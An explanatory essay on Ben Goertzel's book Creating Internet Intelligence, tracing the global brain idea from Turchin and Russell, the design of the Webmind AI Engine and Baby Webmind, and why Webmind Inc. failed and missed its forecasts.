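# Ben Goertzel's Creating Internet Intelligence and the prediction of an emergent global brain

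## What did Goertzel mean by an emerging global brain?

*Creating Internet Intelligence* (2001) is a book about the future of the Internet by Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. Its central hypothesis is that the world's computer and communication networks will one day evolve into an autonomous intelligent system. Goertzel recommended steps engineers could take at once to encourage and shape this change, and he described software his team had written to start it, chiefly a program called the Webmind AI Engine. The book's subtitle ends with "the Emerging Global Brain". A global brain, in the general sense, is a worldwide distributed intelligence formed by people, computers and the links between them.

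Kluwer Academic/Plenum published Goertzel's book in hardback on 31 December 2001 with a copyright date of 2002, so catalogues list different years. The book has 330 pages and is volume 18 in a series on systems science. A paperback and an e-book followed in 2012. Goertzel's company, Webmind Inc., shut down before the hardback came out.

After an opening chapter called "The Coming Evolution", the book has three parts. "Mind as Network" defines intelligence, discusses some philosophy of mind, and presents Goertzel's own theory of how minds work. "Reconceptualizing the Internet" treats the Internet as a computer, an economy, and a possible brain. "Building Internet Minds and Worlds" covers the engineering: a way for programs to communicate, the software itself, its commercial uses, and an architecture for an intelligent Internet. The five appendices include the specification of a language for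 AI programs and a design for a quantum computer.

Much of this material is older than the book. Goertzel wrote the manuscript *Wild Computing* between March 1997 and March 1999, and five of its nine chapter titles reappear in the book with little or no change. Carl Henning Reschke, who reviewed the book for a social simulation journal in 2005, liked it but thought some parts looked "stuck together". His one substantive complaint was that Goertzel often alluded to evolution but never discussed it properly, even though it might affect what happens when many adaptive programs interact.

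### Where the idea came from

Goertzel took his main concept from Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Turchin described evolution as a series of metasystem transitions, in which separate wholes become parts of a larger whole that governs them, as when free-living cells became parts of a body. He expected people to make a similar transition, joining into a "superbeing" by connecting their nervous systems directly.

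In his April 2001 essay *The Webmind AI Engine*, Goertzel explained the concept by comparing how easily a system can be explained through its parts or as a whole. He conceded that, with enough time and patience, one could explain a human body cell by cell, but it is much easier to explain it as a body. In a puddle of paramecia, the single cells are the natural place to start because the population has few interesting properties of its own. This comparison gives a rough test for the Internet. In 2001, the best way to explain events online was to talk about particular websites, e-mail viruses and shopping programs. Goertzel expected that the best way to explain any one part of the Net would eventually be to refer to the whole, and he bet that this was no more than ten years away. He did not say how to measure which explanation was better, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the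 moment had come.

The phrase "global brain" comes from Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, who used it in a book of the early 1980s. Russell listed 19 characteristics of living systems and found 18 of them in human society. The missing one was reproduction, since humanity had not yet colonised another planet. Computers played only a small role in his account. He thought that society was nearing a threshold of size and complexity, and that meditation and similar practices would bring its awakening closer. Goertzel recalled in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an undated essay from about 1996, that he first regarded the book as high-quality science fiction. He changed his mind years later, after he began thinking about an intelligent Web.

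Around 1990 Turchin set up the Principia Cybernetica Project with two of his followers, Cliff Joslyn and Francis Heylighen, a systems scientist at the Free University of Brussels. Its members used the Internet to write a philosophy together. Goertzel (2000), in *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, described their hope that the Net would be a medium for moving collectively toward truth, and admitted that this sounded odd in an age of banner ads and day-trading. In 1996 Heylighen and Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, a small circle with its own mailing list. Turchin and Russell joined, as did the biologist Gregory Stock and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress. Only people who had published on the subject could belong, and Goertzel wrote that he barely qualified, with a rough draft on his own website.

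Russell and Mayer-Kress both argued that because a brain has about ten billion neurons and the Earth will soon have about ten billion people, a new level of organisation should appear. Heylighen has since criticised this argument in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, his history of the global brain idea. He calls it a coarse analogy and points out that the usual figure for the brain is now 100 billion neurons. He also objects, more fundamentally, that it does not explain how or why a new level would emerge. Goertzel found the same gap in the group's thinking. He wrote that only he, Heylighen and Heylighen's student Johan Bollen had thought seriously about what to build, and that most of the others assumed commercial software was already moving the Web toward intelligence.

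### A Web mind, a societal mind and their fusion

Goertzel used "global brain" as an umbrella term, and a good deal of confusion disappears once the things under it have separate names.

Goertzel's main subject was the global Web mind, the Internet itself working as one intelligent system that would at first be separate from human minds. People would deal with it through a screen or a headset, much as they would deal with any other being. He distinguished it from the artificial intelligences in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, which live inside the Net.

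Goertzel used the term "global societal mind" for Russell's idea, in which humanity as a whole becomes the thinker and technology only helps. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* similarly defines the global brain as all people together with their computers and communication links. It is explicitly not an autonomous entity, and it would cease to exist if people stopped using the network. Goertzel's Web mind, by contrast, was supposed to be an independent intelligence.

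In the next stage, which Goertzel called Phase Two in the essay of about 1996, humans would be drawn into the Web mind and become part of a collective human and digital entity. They might join physically, by copying their minds into computers or wiring the network to their senses, or through their behaviour alone, as more of their work and leisure moved online and left its patterns in the network's memory. He thought that some people were already joining through their behaviour and that the physical merger would eventually follow, although he labelled that an "optimistic speculation". By April 2001 he was using Turchin's vocabulary to describe the sequence as two metasystem transitions, in which the Net would first become a mind and then merge with its users.

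The distinction also explains why he resisted comparisons with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit who wrote of a "noosphere", a layer of thought around the Earth. Journalists in the 1990s often said that Teilhard had foreseen the Internet. Goertzel replied that Teilhard expected humanity to become a mind, but that humanity would first build one.

### Why a network could count as a mind

To make the global brain more than a metaphor, Goertzel needed a definition of intelligence that did not depend on brains. In his 1993 book *The Structure of Intelligence*, he had defined it as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. In *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (2002), he added that, all else equal, a system is more intelligent if the goals it can achieve have greater total complexity, or if it can achieve them in more complex environments.

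Goertzel defined complexity as the amount of pattern in a thing. A process P is a pattern in X if P produces X, at least approximately, and is simpler than X. For example, a short rule that generates a long string of digits is a pattern in that string. Emergence is the pattern that appears when two things are put together, beyond what each contains alone. The mind of an intelligent system is then the set of patterns in the system, plus those that emerge between it and its surroundings.

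The definition is purely behavioural, so it doesn't require neurons or a body. As Goertzel stressed in his April 2001 essay, how a system achieves its goals "under the hood" is a separate matter. He thought the Turing test was of little use as a guide to building anything, because a program without a human body has no reason to pass for a human. The Internet supplies the complex environment, full of text, data and people with questions. In *Mind as Network and Emergence* (1999), a chapter of *Wild Computing*, Goertzel described human thought as a network of mental states that emerges from a network of cells. He held that the states of programs on the Internet could organise themselves in the same way. The psynet model, his theory of mind as a network of interacting agents, was meant to specify how.

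This argument shows that a network *could* be a mind, but not that connecting enough computers will produce one, as Goertzel acknowledged. He wrote that a clever program can live on the Web without giving the Web as a whole a mind. Because the organisation matters as much as the parts, wiring up any population of such programs would work no better than connecting pieces of cerebral cortex at random.

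The definition is also imprecise. Measuring pattern requires first choosing a way to measure simplicity, and Goertzel acknowledged in 2002 that nobody had yet used the formal versions for a calculation or a proof. It is unclear whose goals count. If a network helps millions of people achieve their own complex goals, it is hard to tell from the definition alone whether the network has achieved anything itself.

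### The dispute over sanity and freedom

Members of the Global Brain Group agreed on so much that Goertzel found the lack of argument the most striking thing about their mailing list. They did argue about whether a global brain would be good. He recorded the exchange in his essay of about 1996 and reused it in *Wild Computing*. (In the book, the chapter on long-term moral questions opens with Goertzel mocking the author's duty to play "the long-haired guru atop the virtual mountain".)

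Russell started the discussion with a thread titled "Superorganism: Sane or Insane". He had no doubt that a global brain was developing, but he worried that human society behaves like a cancer, which grows at the expense of the body it depends on and finally kills it. He traced this to individual consciousness, which he considered self-centred, materialistic and out of date. He thought the global brain would inherit this behaviour unless people changed inwardly. Turchin largely agreed, and his "optimistic scenario" was a calamity terrible enough to force change but mild enough to leave survivors. Stock rejected the premise because he saw selfishness as biologically natural and modern society as a success.

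Mayer-Kress disputed the inference, arguing that the parts of any complex system look after themselves and can still form a coherent whole. A part will support the larger structure once it recognises that it is better off doing so, as when citizens pay taxes. This requires communication between the parts that is strong enough to stop any of them from growing at the expense of the rest. In a society, that could mean detecting and suppressing violations of global rules. His examples were China deciding against mass car ownership and Brazil finding it profitable to keep its rainforest. He added that even an embryonic global brain would differ from a cancer because it would be a coherent structure.

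This is a good answer to the claim that selfish people must produce a selfish whole. It is weaker as a forecast, because it assumes that the necessary coordination will develop. Heylighen's later history is more cautious about that. Biologists who study how competing individuals became cooperating parts of larger organisms find that such transitions are rare and difficult, since free riders can exploit the cooperators. Heylighen concluded that humanity was not yet a superorganism and that fundamental obstacles remained. Goertzel also noted that Mayer-Kress had shown only that human neurosis need not spread to the global brain, and had not said whether the global brain might be insane in some way of its own.

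Mayer-Kress's remedy is also very close to what Paulo Garrido feared. Writing on the Principia Cybernetica mailing list, Garrido argued that society is justified only as a tool for enlarging the power and freedom of individuals. An organism, he said, has to restrict what its components can do, and here "the components are us". If society turned into an organism with a brain, he wrote, "most probably we should KILL such a being". His one exception was a system that enlarged the freedom of every individual in it.

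Goertzel called Garrido's objection somewhat paranoid in tone but well thought out. He replied that every major social change removes some freedoms and brings others, and that moral standards vary between cultures. In the earlier essay he added that the global brain would be good in some ways and bad in others, but above all irresistible, because people never give up a powerful technology once they have it. Predicting that people will get a global brain anyway does not really answer Garrido's question of whether they should want one.

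Principia Cybernetica's FAQ contains a more direct defence. It argues that shared rules can increase freedom, as traffic rules do, and that a global brain needs diversity because a collective in which everyone thought alike would be no smarter than one person. It adds that an intelligent web would only give advice, which users could ignore. These reassurances suit a system that people control collectively, but they are less convincing for an autonomous Web mind of the kind Goertzel envisioned. He seems to have known this. When members of the list discussed in 1999 whether people would end up like ants in a colony, one observed that churches and empires had long been larger than any individual. Goertzel answered that a bureaucracy has a much less intense consciousness than a human. For him the open question was how much control the new system would have, and whether it would resemble another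 social institution or something that "invades our minds".

Goertzel was more definite on Russell's question. People usually call someone insane when that person's picture of self and world departs too far from everyone else's. A global brain has no peers to compare it with, so Goertzel treated it as a collection of subpersonalities and asked whether they understood one another. Sanity in this sense is an engineering problem. Designers can write software whose parts cooperate, and people and AI programs can repair faults while the system runs, which people can do only very crudely with a human brain. But internal harmony does not resolve Russell's worry, because a system whose parts understood one another perfectly could still damage the people and the planet it depended on.

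Goertzel himself pointed to another weakness. Engineers work for employers, and he conceded that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest. He hoped that a saner Web mind would make humanity saner, and so less likely to let greed take over the Web mind, but he didn't explain what would start this cycle. When he repeated the passage in *Wild Computing*, he was chairman and chief technology officer of Intelligenesis (later renamed Webmind Inc.), the start-up trying to build and sell the software.

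## How was the Internet supposed to become a mind?

Goertzel's plan began with a shortage of computing power. In his essay of about 1996 on the global Web mind, he called scale the most serious problem in AI, because the best computers were nowhere near as powerful as a chicken's brain. Researchers had to test their programs on very simple problems, so they couldn't tell whether a method that worked would still work at a realistic size, or whether one that failed would have worked on a bigger machine. Goertzel also expected "threshold effects", in which a process inefficient in a small system becomes far more efficient once the system passes a certain size.

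His solution was to use all the computers on the Web at once. He wrote that together they could support human-level intelligence, though no single machine could. His own figures don't really support this. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion to 10 trillion neurons, and that a typical workstation could run a network of hundreds of highly simplified ones. Even at a thousand neurons per workstation, his lowest estimate for the brain would require 100 million workstations, more than the Internet had at the time. Modeling one neuron accurately took about a whole low-end workstation, which raises the total to at least 100 billion. So his argument depended on the Internet growing, or on a mind needing much less computing power than a simulated brain.

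The essay's argument depends on the computers of its day, so its date matters. One online archive lists it as Goertzel (2002), *World Wide Brain*. But Goertzel discussed a magazine piece from mid-1996 and promised a prototype for mid-1997, so he must have written the essay between those dates. Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* dates Goertzel's proposal for a "WorldWideBrain" to 1996.

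Goertzel used a calculation to argue against building one giant machine. If engineers started wiring together 100,000 of the best chips on the market in 1996, and chip speed doubled every 18 months, the best chips would be four times as fast by the time they finished in 1999. The new machine would equal only 25,000 of those chips, and by 2002 it would equal only 6,250 of the best chips then available (Goertzel wrote "around 6,500"). He concluded that AI needs hardware whose parts people can keep replacing, and that the Web could already provide it.

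The calculation leaves out a good deal. The giant machine falls behind newer ones, though its own speed doesn't change. That is a reason to make its parts replaceable, but not to scatter them around the world, since a warehouse full of ordinary PCs also has replaceable parts. Scattering them makes communication much slower, because chips inside one machine exchange data far faster than home computers at the ends of telephone lines. On Goertzel's own theory, the parts of a mind interact constantly, so the number of chips is a poor guide to what they can do together.

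Goertzel knew about the problem. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript he wrote with his father Ted, a sociologist, conceded a "serious loss of efficiency" when long cables and complex software protocols replace the wiring inside a machine. The Goertzels answered that mass production had made ordinary computers so cheap that a network of them was better value than a purpose-built parallel machine. Ben Goertzel had tried two such machines, a Cray whose processors all had to do the same thing at the same time and a more flexible Connection Machine that was very awkward to program. The economic argument is convincing for computers in one building, but much less so for millions of home PCs.

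### A mind made of agents

More hardware would not be enough without a theory of how to organise it. In Goertzel's psynet model, a mind is a system of agents that transform, create and destroy one another. He called them "magicians" in the 1990s and "actors" by 2001. Many of them recognise patterns in the outside world or in other agents, and a pattern that one agent finds can become a new agent. Agents also pass attention to related agents.

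Most agents disappear quickly, so Goertzel had to explain how anything in a mind lasts. He gave the example of three agents in which A and B together produce C, B and C produce A, and A and C produce B. Each agent soon disappears, but the other two recreate it, so the group lasts. This self-production is called autopoiesis. Goertzel considered thoughts, feelings and beliefs to be groups of this kind.

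These groups then have to arrange themselves into what he called a dual network, which combines a hierarchy with a web of associations. The hierarchy is like the one in the visual system, where detectors for lines feed detectors for shapes, which feed the recognition of whole scenes. The web links related things, as human memory does. The two structures must fit together. *Webmind* (Goertzel, 2001), another essay from April of that year, compares the network to a library catalogue that keeps reorganising itself. Each topic sits under a broader one and also links to related topics, and a new heading makes sense only if the items under it are related.

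A finite mind must also forget. It can keep the generalisation that birds fly while losing its memories of individual birds. Goertzel saw reasoning largely as a way to cope with this loss. A mind that no longer remembers seeing a bird fall can still combine "birds fly" with "flying objects can fall" and conclude that birds can fall. Finally, some agents recognise the mind as a whole, and these make up its self.

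Goertzel claimed that a dual network of such agents is both necessary and sufficient for mind, a strong claim with little evidence for it. In the essay of about 1996, he admitted that nobody had demonstrated the model in any "specific and definitive way", though he considered it consistent with everything known from psychology, neurobiology and computer science. Consistency is weak support for a theory this abstract. He joked that the scientists in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, who meet an intelligent ocean, could have used the model to understand it and perhaps to build another.

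### From Web pages to the AI Engine

At first Goertzel planned to apply the model to the Web directly. Each page would be an agent, and software would add weighted links to the ones people had made. A new page would move around the network until it found its natural neighbours. Websites running the software, which he called MindSites, would pass activation to one another and search one another's pages for useful links. A MindSite at the University of Western Australia would keep a rough index of the one at the University of South Australia, rather than a copy, and use it to decide when to search there. Since nobody controls the Web, Goertzel hoped to "seduce" it toward intelligence one site at a time.

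By 2001 the agents had moved inside a separate program, the Webmind AI Engine. It stored knowledge as nodes, of about 100 types, and joined them with about a dozen types of link. A similarity link joins two things that resemble each other, and an inheritance link says that one thing is a kind or an instance of another. The "thinking" consisted of many processes that worked on this one network:

- **Spreading activation.** Each node passes some of its activation along its links. A formula combines a node's activation with the usefulness of recent work on it, and the result determines how much processor time the node gets.
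- **Building links.** Small programs called wanderers move between nodes, compare the links they already have, and add new ones.
- **Reasoning.** Another process picks important nodes that it has not dealt with lately and looks for logical relations between them, using rules for uncertain knowledge.
- **Creating and deleting.** The engine merges or splits nodes to form new concepts, and removes those that have become unimportant.

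People could also enter knowledge by hand in KNOW, a formal language that closely matches the nodes and links. Goertzel's example was the sentence "John gives the book to Mary". Without its enclosing brackets, the main line of the translation is:

`give John Mary book1 (1.0 0.9)`

The first word is a relation, which the engine stores as a link. The next three are the nodes it joins, which are the giver, the receiver and one particular book. Another line gives book1 an inheritance link to the general concept "book", meaning that it is a book. The last line makes John the book's author, a fact that is not in the English sentence.

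Goertzel did not explain the two numbers. They are probably a truth value of the kind that Pei Wang, the company's director of research, had developed for his own reasoning system. That system greatly influenced the engine's. In Wang's system the first number is frequency, the share of the evidence that supports the statement. The second is confidence, which approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. For an amount of evidence *w*, confidence is *w*/(*w* + *k*), where *k* is a constant, usually 1. On this reading, (1.0 0.9) means that all the evidence is favourable and amounts to nine observations. A single favourable observation would give (1.0 0.5). The engine could therefore distinguish a claim supported by one observation from a claim supported by a thousand, even if nothing contradicted either.

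The hardest process was schema learning. A schema is a small program for perceiving, acting or thinking. The engine would look for an important goal that it was failing to achieve in an important situation, and assemble candidate schemas at random from components that had helped with similar goals. It would use reasoning to estimate how well each candidate would work, swap parts between the better ones, make random changes, and repeat. This is genetic programming, an established method for evolving programs, with reasoning added to judge the candidates.

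Goertzel had high hopes that the AI Engine would learn to improve its own code. Because the Engine is itself a large program, he saw this as another problem in schema learning, to be attempted after people had taught it programming and AI theory. He expected it to then take a few years, rather than minutes, to reach superhuman intelligence. He also acknowledged that his team's experience with much simpler schemas suggested how hard this would be.

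### Teaching Baby Webmind

Goertzel thought a mind could never learn mainly from typed-in facts. The finished engine would start as an "unformed infant", and people would raise it through an interface called Baby Webmind. The interface had a chat window, buttons for reward and punishment, and controls for teachers to report their own emotions. It also displayed the importance of the engine's "feeling nodes", a crude readout of its emotional state.

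Baby Webmind's world was a collection of computer files. It could perceive files, folders and web addresses and carry out several dozen basic operations on them, which would give it and its teachers something in common to talk about. Its top goal was to be happy, and its happiness rose when it discovered something interesting, when a teacher pressed the reward button, or when the people around it were happy. Goertzel planned to revise this definition of happiness by hand as the system matured, much as he believed evolution had programmed human sources of happiness to change with age.

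Critics told Goertzel that text and numbers were too poor an environment for a growing mind. He allowed that it might eventually need eyes and ears, but mostly dismissed the complaint as anthropomorphism. He thought that relating numbers to text, such as market prices to news, could serve the same purpose for it as relating sight to sound does for people.

### Spreading the work across the Net

Schema learning needed enormous computing power but not quick answers, so Webworld, the AI Engine's companion system, was meant to spread the work across home computers. People would download a light version of the software that could run on a PC with modest memory and a slow connection. AI Engines would send these machines background problems in schema learning and language learning, and the machines would exchange agents and messages with the engines and with one another. Goertzel compared Webworld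 with SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, but he considered Webworld more complex and powerful.

This division of labour is a sensible way to deal with the slow links that the chip calculation left out. Testing thousands of candidate programs suits scattered machines because each test can run separately. But the engine was supposed to evaluate candidates partly by reasoning from its store of knowledge, and Webworld could take only tasks that involved little data. Goertzel did not explain how to separate the testing from this reasoning.

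Webworld also changed the role of the home PC. In the essay of about 1996, the world's computers together were to form the brain. By 2001 Goertzel thought that a few dozen powerful PCs could handle everything except schema learning and real-time conversation, and that a single supercomputer could probably manage the conversation. The millions of home machines would now supply extra computing power. In *Webworld*, the book's chapter on the system, Goertzel and Bugaj (2002) introduced it through artificial life, meaning programs that move around and interact but cannot reason in complex ways or use language well. They wrote that the field aims to build an artificial animal rather than an artificial person.

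Each mind would run on its own cluster of AI servers. Some clusters would use the AI Engine and others rival systems, but all would share a common language. Goertzel expected the clusters collectively to "drive" the Net. They would distribute problems to home computers through Webworld or something similar, and supply intelligence to the commercial servers that handled shopping, payments and stock control. Some clusters would serve many businesses for a fee. Others would belong to one company; a portal like Yahoo, for example, might keep an AI cluster behind its website.

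### From many minds to one

These clusters would give the Internet many minds, which Goertzel expected to combine into a single global Web mind. He called this a metasystem transition and thought that a similar one had to happen inside every mind. Simple components first combine into modules that each do one job, and the modules then combine into a mind with abilities that none of them has alone. The global Web mind would form in the same way at a higher level, with whole AI systems as the parts.

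Goertzel expected commerce to drive much of the Internet's change into a mind. AI programs would act for websites, individuals, companies and governments. Buyers and sellers would negotiate directly, sometimes in large groups that AI programs had assembled from people with similar tastes. The only remaining middlemen would deal in information. The programs would interact so intensively that they would form "something halfway between a society of AI's and an emergent mind".

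Joining separate AI Engines into one mind is the weakest step in the plan. Goertzel had already conceded that agents joined at random would not make a mind, so something has to organise them. Inside one AI Engine, the organisation is fairly clear because all the processes work on the same nodes, one formula distributes processor time, and one set of goals determines which schemas get credit. None of this exists between engines with different owners. Each would have its own memory and goals, and the goals would often conflict, since a buyer's program would try to lower the price and a seller's would try to raise it. Intense interaction among such programs might only produce a very fast market, and few people would call a market a mind, even though its prices already depend on the whole system.

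Goertzel's best reply is that the line between a society and a mind is "somewhat fuzzy" on the Web. He imagined layers of overlapping intelligent systems, each with a self, and worked out how a MindSite might acquire one. From the pages that other sites sent it, a site could infer how each of them saw it. These images would cluster into a few "subselves". His own website, for example, attracted academics, science fiction readers and fans of the actress Julie Delpy, and would have had a subself for each group. The Web as a whole has no peers, but it might learn about itself by interacting with humanity.

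This makes it plausible that a society of programs could gradually become more like a mind, but it gives no reason to expect that commercial programs would. The MindSites would at least have run the same software and shared activation, whereas the 2001 plan relied on a common language and whatever the owners found useful.

In his 2005 review, Reschke made the related criticism that although Goertzel had explained emergence very clearly, he had not properly distinguished emergence through interaction from emergence through combination. The distinction matters because the project was supposed to let people merge software "brains", and Reschke wanted to know what would happen when they did. He mentioned work at Brandeis University that simulated the effects of symbiotic combination, although no emergence occurred in it. He raised the question of merging as part of his complaint that the book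 neglected evolution.

Goertzel did include evolution within a single mind. In *Wild Computing* he measured an agent's fitness by how much pattern emerges between it and its neighbours. Agents that fit well tend to stay where they are while others move, which also rearranges the larger mental programs they belong to. Schema learning is evolutionary too. Reschke's criticism is stronger when applied to the population of AI systems on the Net. Their owners would decide which programs to copy and which to switch off, presumably according to what the programs earned or saved. Goertzel did not show that this selection would favour programs that fit together into a mind over programs that exploit their neighbours.

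In the next metasystem transition, people would fuse with the Web mind. In the book's last chapter, *An Initial Architecture for Internet Intelligence*, Goertzel (2002) called the stage before this the "Intelligent Internet" and expected to make fewer mistakes about it than about later stages. His April 2001 essay gives some idea of the fusion. Every appliance would be on the network, and any spoken word could reach anyone on the planet. An AI system would develop each thought a person expressed and connect it with what other people and programs had said or were likely to say.

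Most of this could describe a very attentive assistant, which people can use without becoming part of it. For a metasystem transition in Turchin's sense, the whole would also have to govern what people do. In the essay of about 1996, Goertzel had suggested that a global Web mind could strongly influence people's behaviour without implants or copied minds, just by influencing the computer environments in which they spent most of their time.

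## Why did Webmind fail, and what does its failure show?

The plan depended on a working AI Engine, and Webmind Inc. ran out of money before it had one. Most of the evidence of how this happened comes from Goertzel. He wrote his account, *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), a week after the company closed, when he was out of work and phoning people for funding. He was candid about his mistakes, but he had a reason to present the software as worth rescuing.

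### From seed money to closure

Goertzel was a research fellow in Perth, Australia, when he met Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, over the Internet in late 1996. She had found his fiction online, and then an article he had written on the global brain. He moved back to the United States in early 1997, they founded Intelligenesis, and he began writing the AI Engine in April. He had tried to write such a program only once before, in 1994, and it had mostly made the computer run out of memory.

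Pazer's family provided seed money in early 1998, enough for about three months. The founders, now six, knew they might not finish a thinking machine in that time, so they planned to support themselves with a simpler product, a program that would predict financial markets by reading the news as well as analysing prices. An article in *The Wall Street Journal* then brought in cash from wealthy readers, a friend's loan averted bankruptcy, and a small Chicago venture capital firm invested in early 1999. More than once, money reached the bank only a couple of hours before payroll went out. One of the Chicago partners pitched the company to others as the "best cocktail party investment" they would ever see, because they would either get rich or have a good story about a swindle.

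In April 1999 Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange trading at the Swiss bank UBS, became chief executive and invested some of his own money. The company had more than 50 staff when it announced his appointment (Intelligenesis, 1999). It eventually employed 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil, and about 50 scientists and engineers worked on the AI Engine at its peak. One employee, Shane Legg, later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

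The market predictor was very hard to sell. In an undated trade report, Rogers relayed the company's results from early tests, which compared five trading models with and without Webmind's data from text. The company said the extra data had raised profits by 300% to more than 1,100%, and the share of winning trades from 57% to about 84%. Investors were interested but didn't invest. Goertzel said this was because the field had too many frauds and too many clever people who had fooled themselves. The investors' caution was reasonable, since a trading model tuned on past prices can do very well in tests and still lose money afterwards.

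The company turned to software that sorts documents into categories, and won a few customers during 2000. Many of the other interested buyers were Internet start-ups, which stopped buying when the stock market crashed. An overseas media company agreed in the summer of 2000 to make a large investment, but pulled out after eight months of negotiation. In its bankruptcy notice, Webmind Inc. wrote that this happened while the two sides were arranging the bank transfer. Siciliano's contacts put together another round of funding, but a major part fell through after the press reported a minor scandal about one of the investors. Webmind Inc. closed on 2 April 2001. The Brazilian engineers, who had known little about the crisis, learned from a short e-mail that it was their last day.

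### How far the engine got

The team had completed version 0.5 of the AI Engine at the start of 2001, the first version in which all the modules ran together across many machines, with millions of nodes and billions of links. The system had more than 750,000 lines of Java code.

The engine also had hundreds of parameters, which controlled things like how speculative its reasoning should be, and they interacted in complex ways. Finding good settings required many experiments, but the engine ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously, let alone run them all. The programmers also had to tune and debug it at the same time, which makes it hard to tell a bad setting from a programming error.

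Faster computers would not have solved the speed problem soon. If chip speed doubled every 18 months, as Goertzel had assumed in his argument against giant machines, a 200-fold improvement would take about eleven and a half years, and a 500-fold improvement more than thirteen. He hoped to get most of the speedup from better software instead. A Brazilian engineer rewrote the most critical parts of the engine in about 5,000 lines of C, which is faster than Java. On 23 June 2001, Goertzel (2001) reported in *Cognitive Bioscience* that three people had completed about a third of a full rewrite in two months. He also admitted that the original Java framework had been a "bad mistake".

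Goertzel called the engine three-quarters complete. That may have been true of the code, but it is a poor measure of how close the engine was to thinking. The team had not yet got Baby Webmind to connect language with its own experience. It was supposed to understand a phrase like "moving to a new house" by analogy with moving files between directories, which Goertzel described as a conjecture. He also acknowledged that the engine was too inefficient for the team to test all its processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. According to the psynet model, a mind emerges from such combinations, so the unfinished quarter contained the main test of the theory. *Artificial IQ* (Sherwood, 2000) described researchers in New York raising Webmind like a child, but the system was still too slow to learn from them.

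Because nobody ran the decisive experiment, Webmind's failure doesn't refute the psynet model, and the engine provides little support for it. Goertzel reported good results from separate parts, for example that the document classifier was 98% accurate when competing products managed 40–60%. But he had also argued against judging progress toward a mind by its parts, because the best way to build an ability in isolation often differs greatly from the best way to build it into a whole system.

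This weakens his answer to critics who thought the engine had too many parameters. He conceded that the problem was "a bit of a worry" and proposed to tune each module separately, then use the results as starting values for the whole. He wrote that those values had so far generally been at least acceptable in the combined system. That is mildly encouraging, but the engine was too slow for serious experiments, so it could not provide much evidence about how well the whole would work.

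### What Goertzel and the company forecast

Forecasts for the software began well before the company collapsed. Goertzel's essay of about 1996 had promised a prototype for mid-1997, and Rogers reported that Intelligenesis expected to have Webmind ready for commercial use by the end of a January, in 1998 at the earliest. The later forecasts are more specific:

| Date made | Source | Forecast | Condition |
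|---|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Intelligenesis | First release of version 1.0 by the end of 1999 | None |
| April 2001 | Webmind Inc. | AI Engine complete in mid-2002 | The schedule before the funding collapsed |
| April 2001 | Goertzel, original essay | First version in 18 to 24 months | Funding secured |
| About June 2001 | Goertzel, revised essay | First version in 9 to 24 months | Funding secured, and "various factors" |
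| 2001 | Goertzel, both versions of the essay | First moderately intelligent conversations in 2002 | New funding before the team dispersed |
| 2001 | Goertzel, both versions of the essay | Possible parity with humans within a couple of years of release | A first version exists |
| June 2001 | Goertzel, business plan | Experiments with a conversational interface to biological data in mid-2002 | First products released, which required funding from August 2001 |

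Both versions of the essay are dated April 2001, but in the revised one Goertzel described work done in the two months since the company dissolved, so he must have finished it around the start of June. His shortest estimate had fallen from 18 months to nine, even though he was still looking for funding. The quick progress of the C rewrite may explain the shorter estimate.

The forecasts also differ on what the finished engine would be. According to the bankruptcy notice, it would be completed in mid-2002 and show "true human-level intelligence". In his essay, Goertzel expected the first version to be much stupider than people overall, though better in some areas. He expected it to reach parity with humans a couple of years after release, which puts parity in about 2004 or 2005 by the release dates he gave. He expected a version dramatically smarter than humans within a few years after that.

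None of this happened, but the forecasts from 2001 are hard to score because nearly all of them depended on funding that did not arrive. The missed dates therefore don't show that those forecasts were wrong, or that Goertzel could have met them with the money. His essay also didn't say how much funding he needed, so it is unclear how much would have been enough to hold him to the date.

The 1999 forecast is easier to judge because it did not depend on funding, and the company kept paying its engineers throughout that year and the next. In April 1999 the company expected to release version 1.0 in about eight months. Two years later it had version 0.5, and Goertzel thought version 1.0 was at least 18 months away. The comparison is a little unfair if "1.0" had come to mean a more ambitious program by then. But when the estimated time to finish a project grows as its developers learn more, there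 is good reason to distrust their next estimate.

### Money or method

The company's closure and the state of its engine need separate explanations. Goertzel's emphasis on money is convincing as an explanation for the closure. He thought Webmind Inc. would have survived, at least for a while, if its last key backer had not withdrawn. He also blamed weak marketing, the lack of an attractive product, and poor coordination between the AI researchers and product developers. For a long time, the company's scientists spent weeks or months helping each new customer use the software without charging for it.

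By June 2001 Goertzel was harsher, writing that Webmind Inc. "never had a credible business model" and that its big mistake was to move from financial prediction to Internet software in 1999, because investors valued Internet companies far more highly than investment funds. The company shelved its prediction software, which later built up an 11-month record of simulated trading on live markets, too late to help. Goertzel accepted substantial responsibility for the technical failures and a smaller share for the business ones. He wrote this in a message asking people to invest in his next company, so he had an incentive to treat the old mistakes as lessons learned.

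Goertzel considered slow research a weaker explanation for Webmind's failure. He compared the company with Cyc, a project that had been entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand since 1984. Cyc had not produced a thinking machine or a popular product, yet it still had funding. This is a good argument that slow research does not have to make a company fail, but it doesn't explain why Webmind's research was slow.

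A lack of money cannot fully explain Webmind's failure. According to Goertzel's own history, the team twice believed it had nearly succeeded while it still had funding. In 1999 the separate modules were growing and beginning to work together, and real intelligence seemed "just around the corner". The agents' growing complexity then strained the code so badly that the team rewrote the core from scratch. Near the end of 2000, the engineers thought they had basically finished building the system and could begin teaching it, but they then found that version 0.5 was hundreds of times too slow.

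The team was confident in 2000 because, according to Goertzel, it could open any textbook on psychology or cognitive science and explain how the design handled every aspect of the mind in it. That is a useful check for gaps, but a design can pass it before anyone runs a program. The worst surprises came from running the software. Coordinating many machines took far more work than expected, and the system learned little language by extracting patterns from text (which language models later did very well, with far more data and computing power). The team turned to grammar rules written by linguists, decided that these were only a partial solution, and then had to design new kinds of agents so the system could learn from experience.

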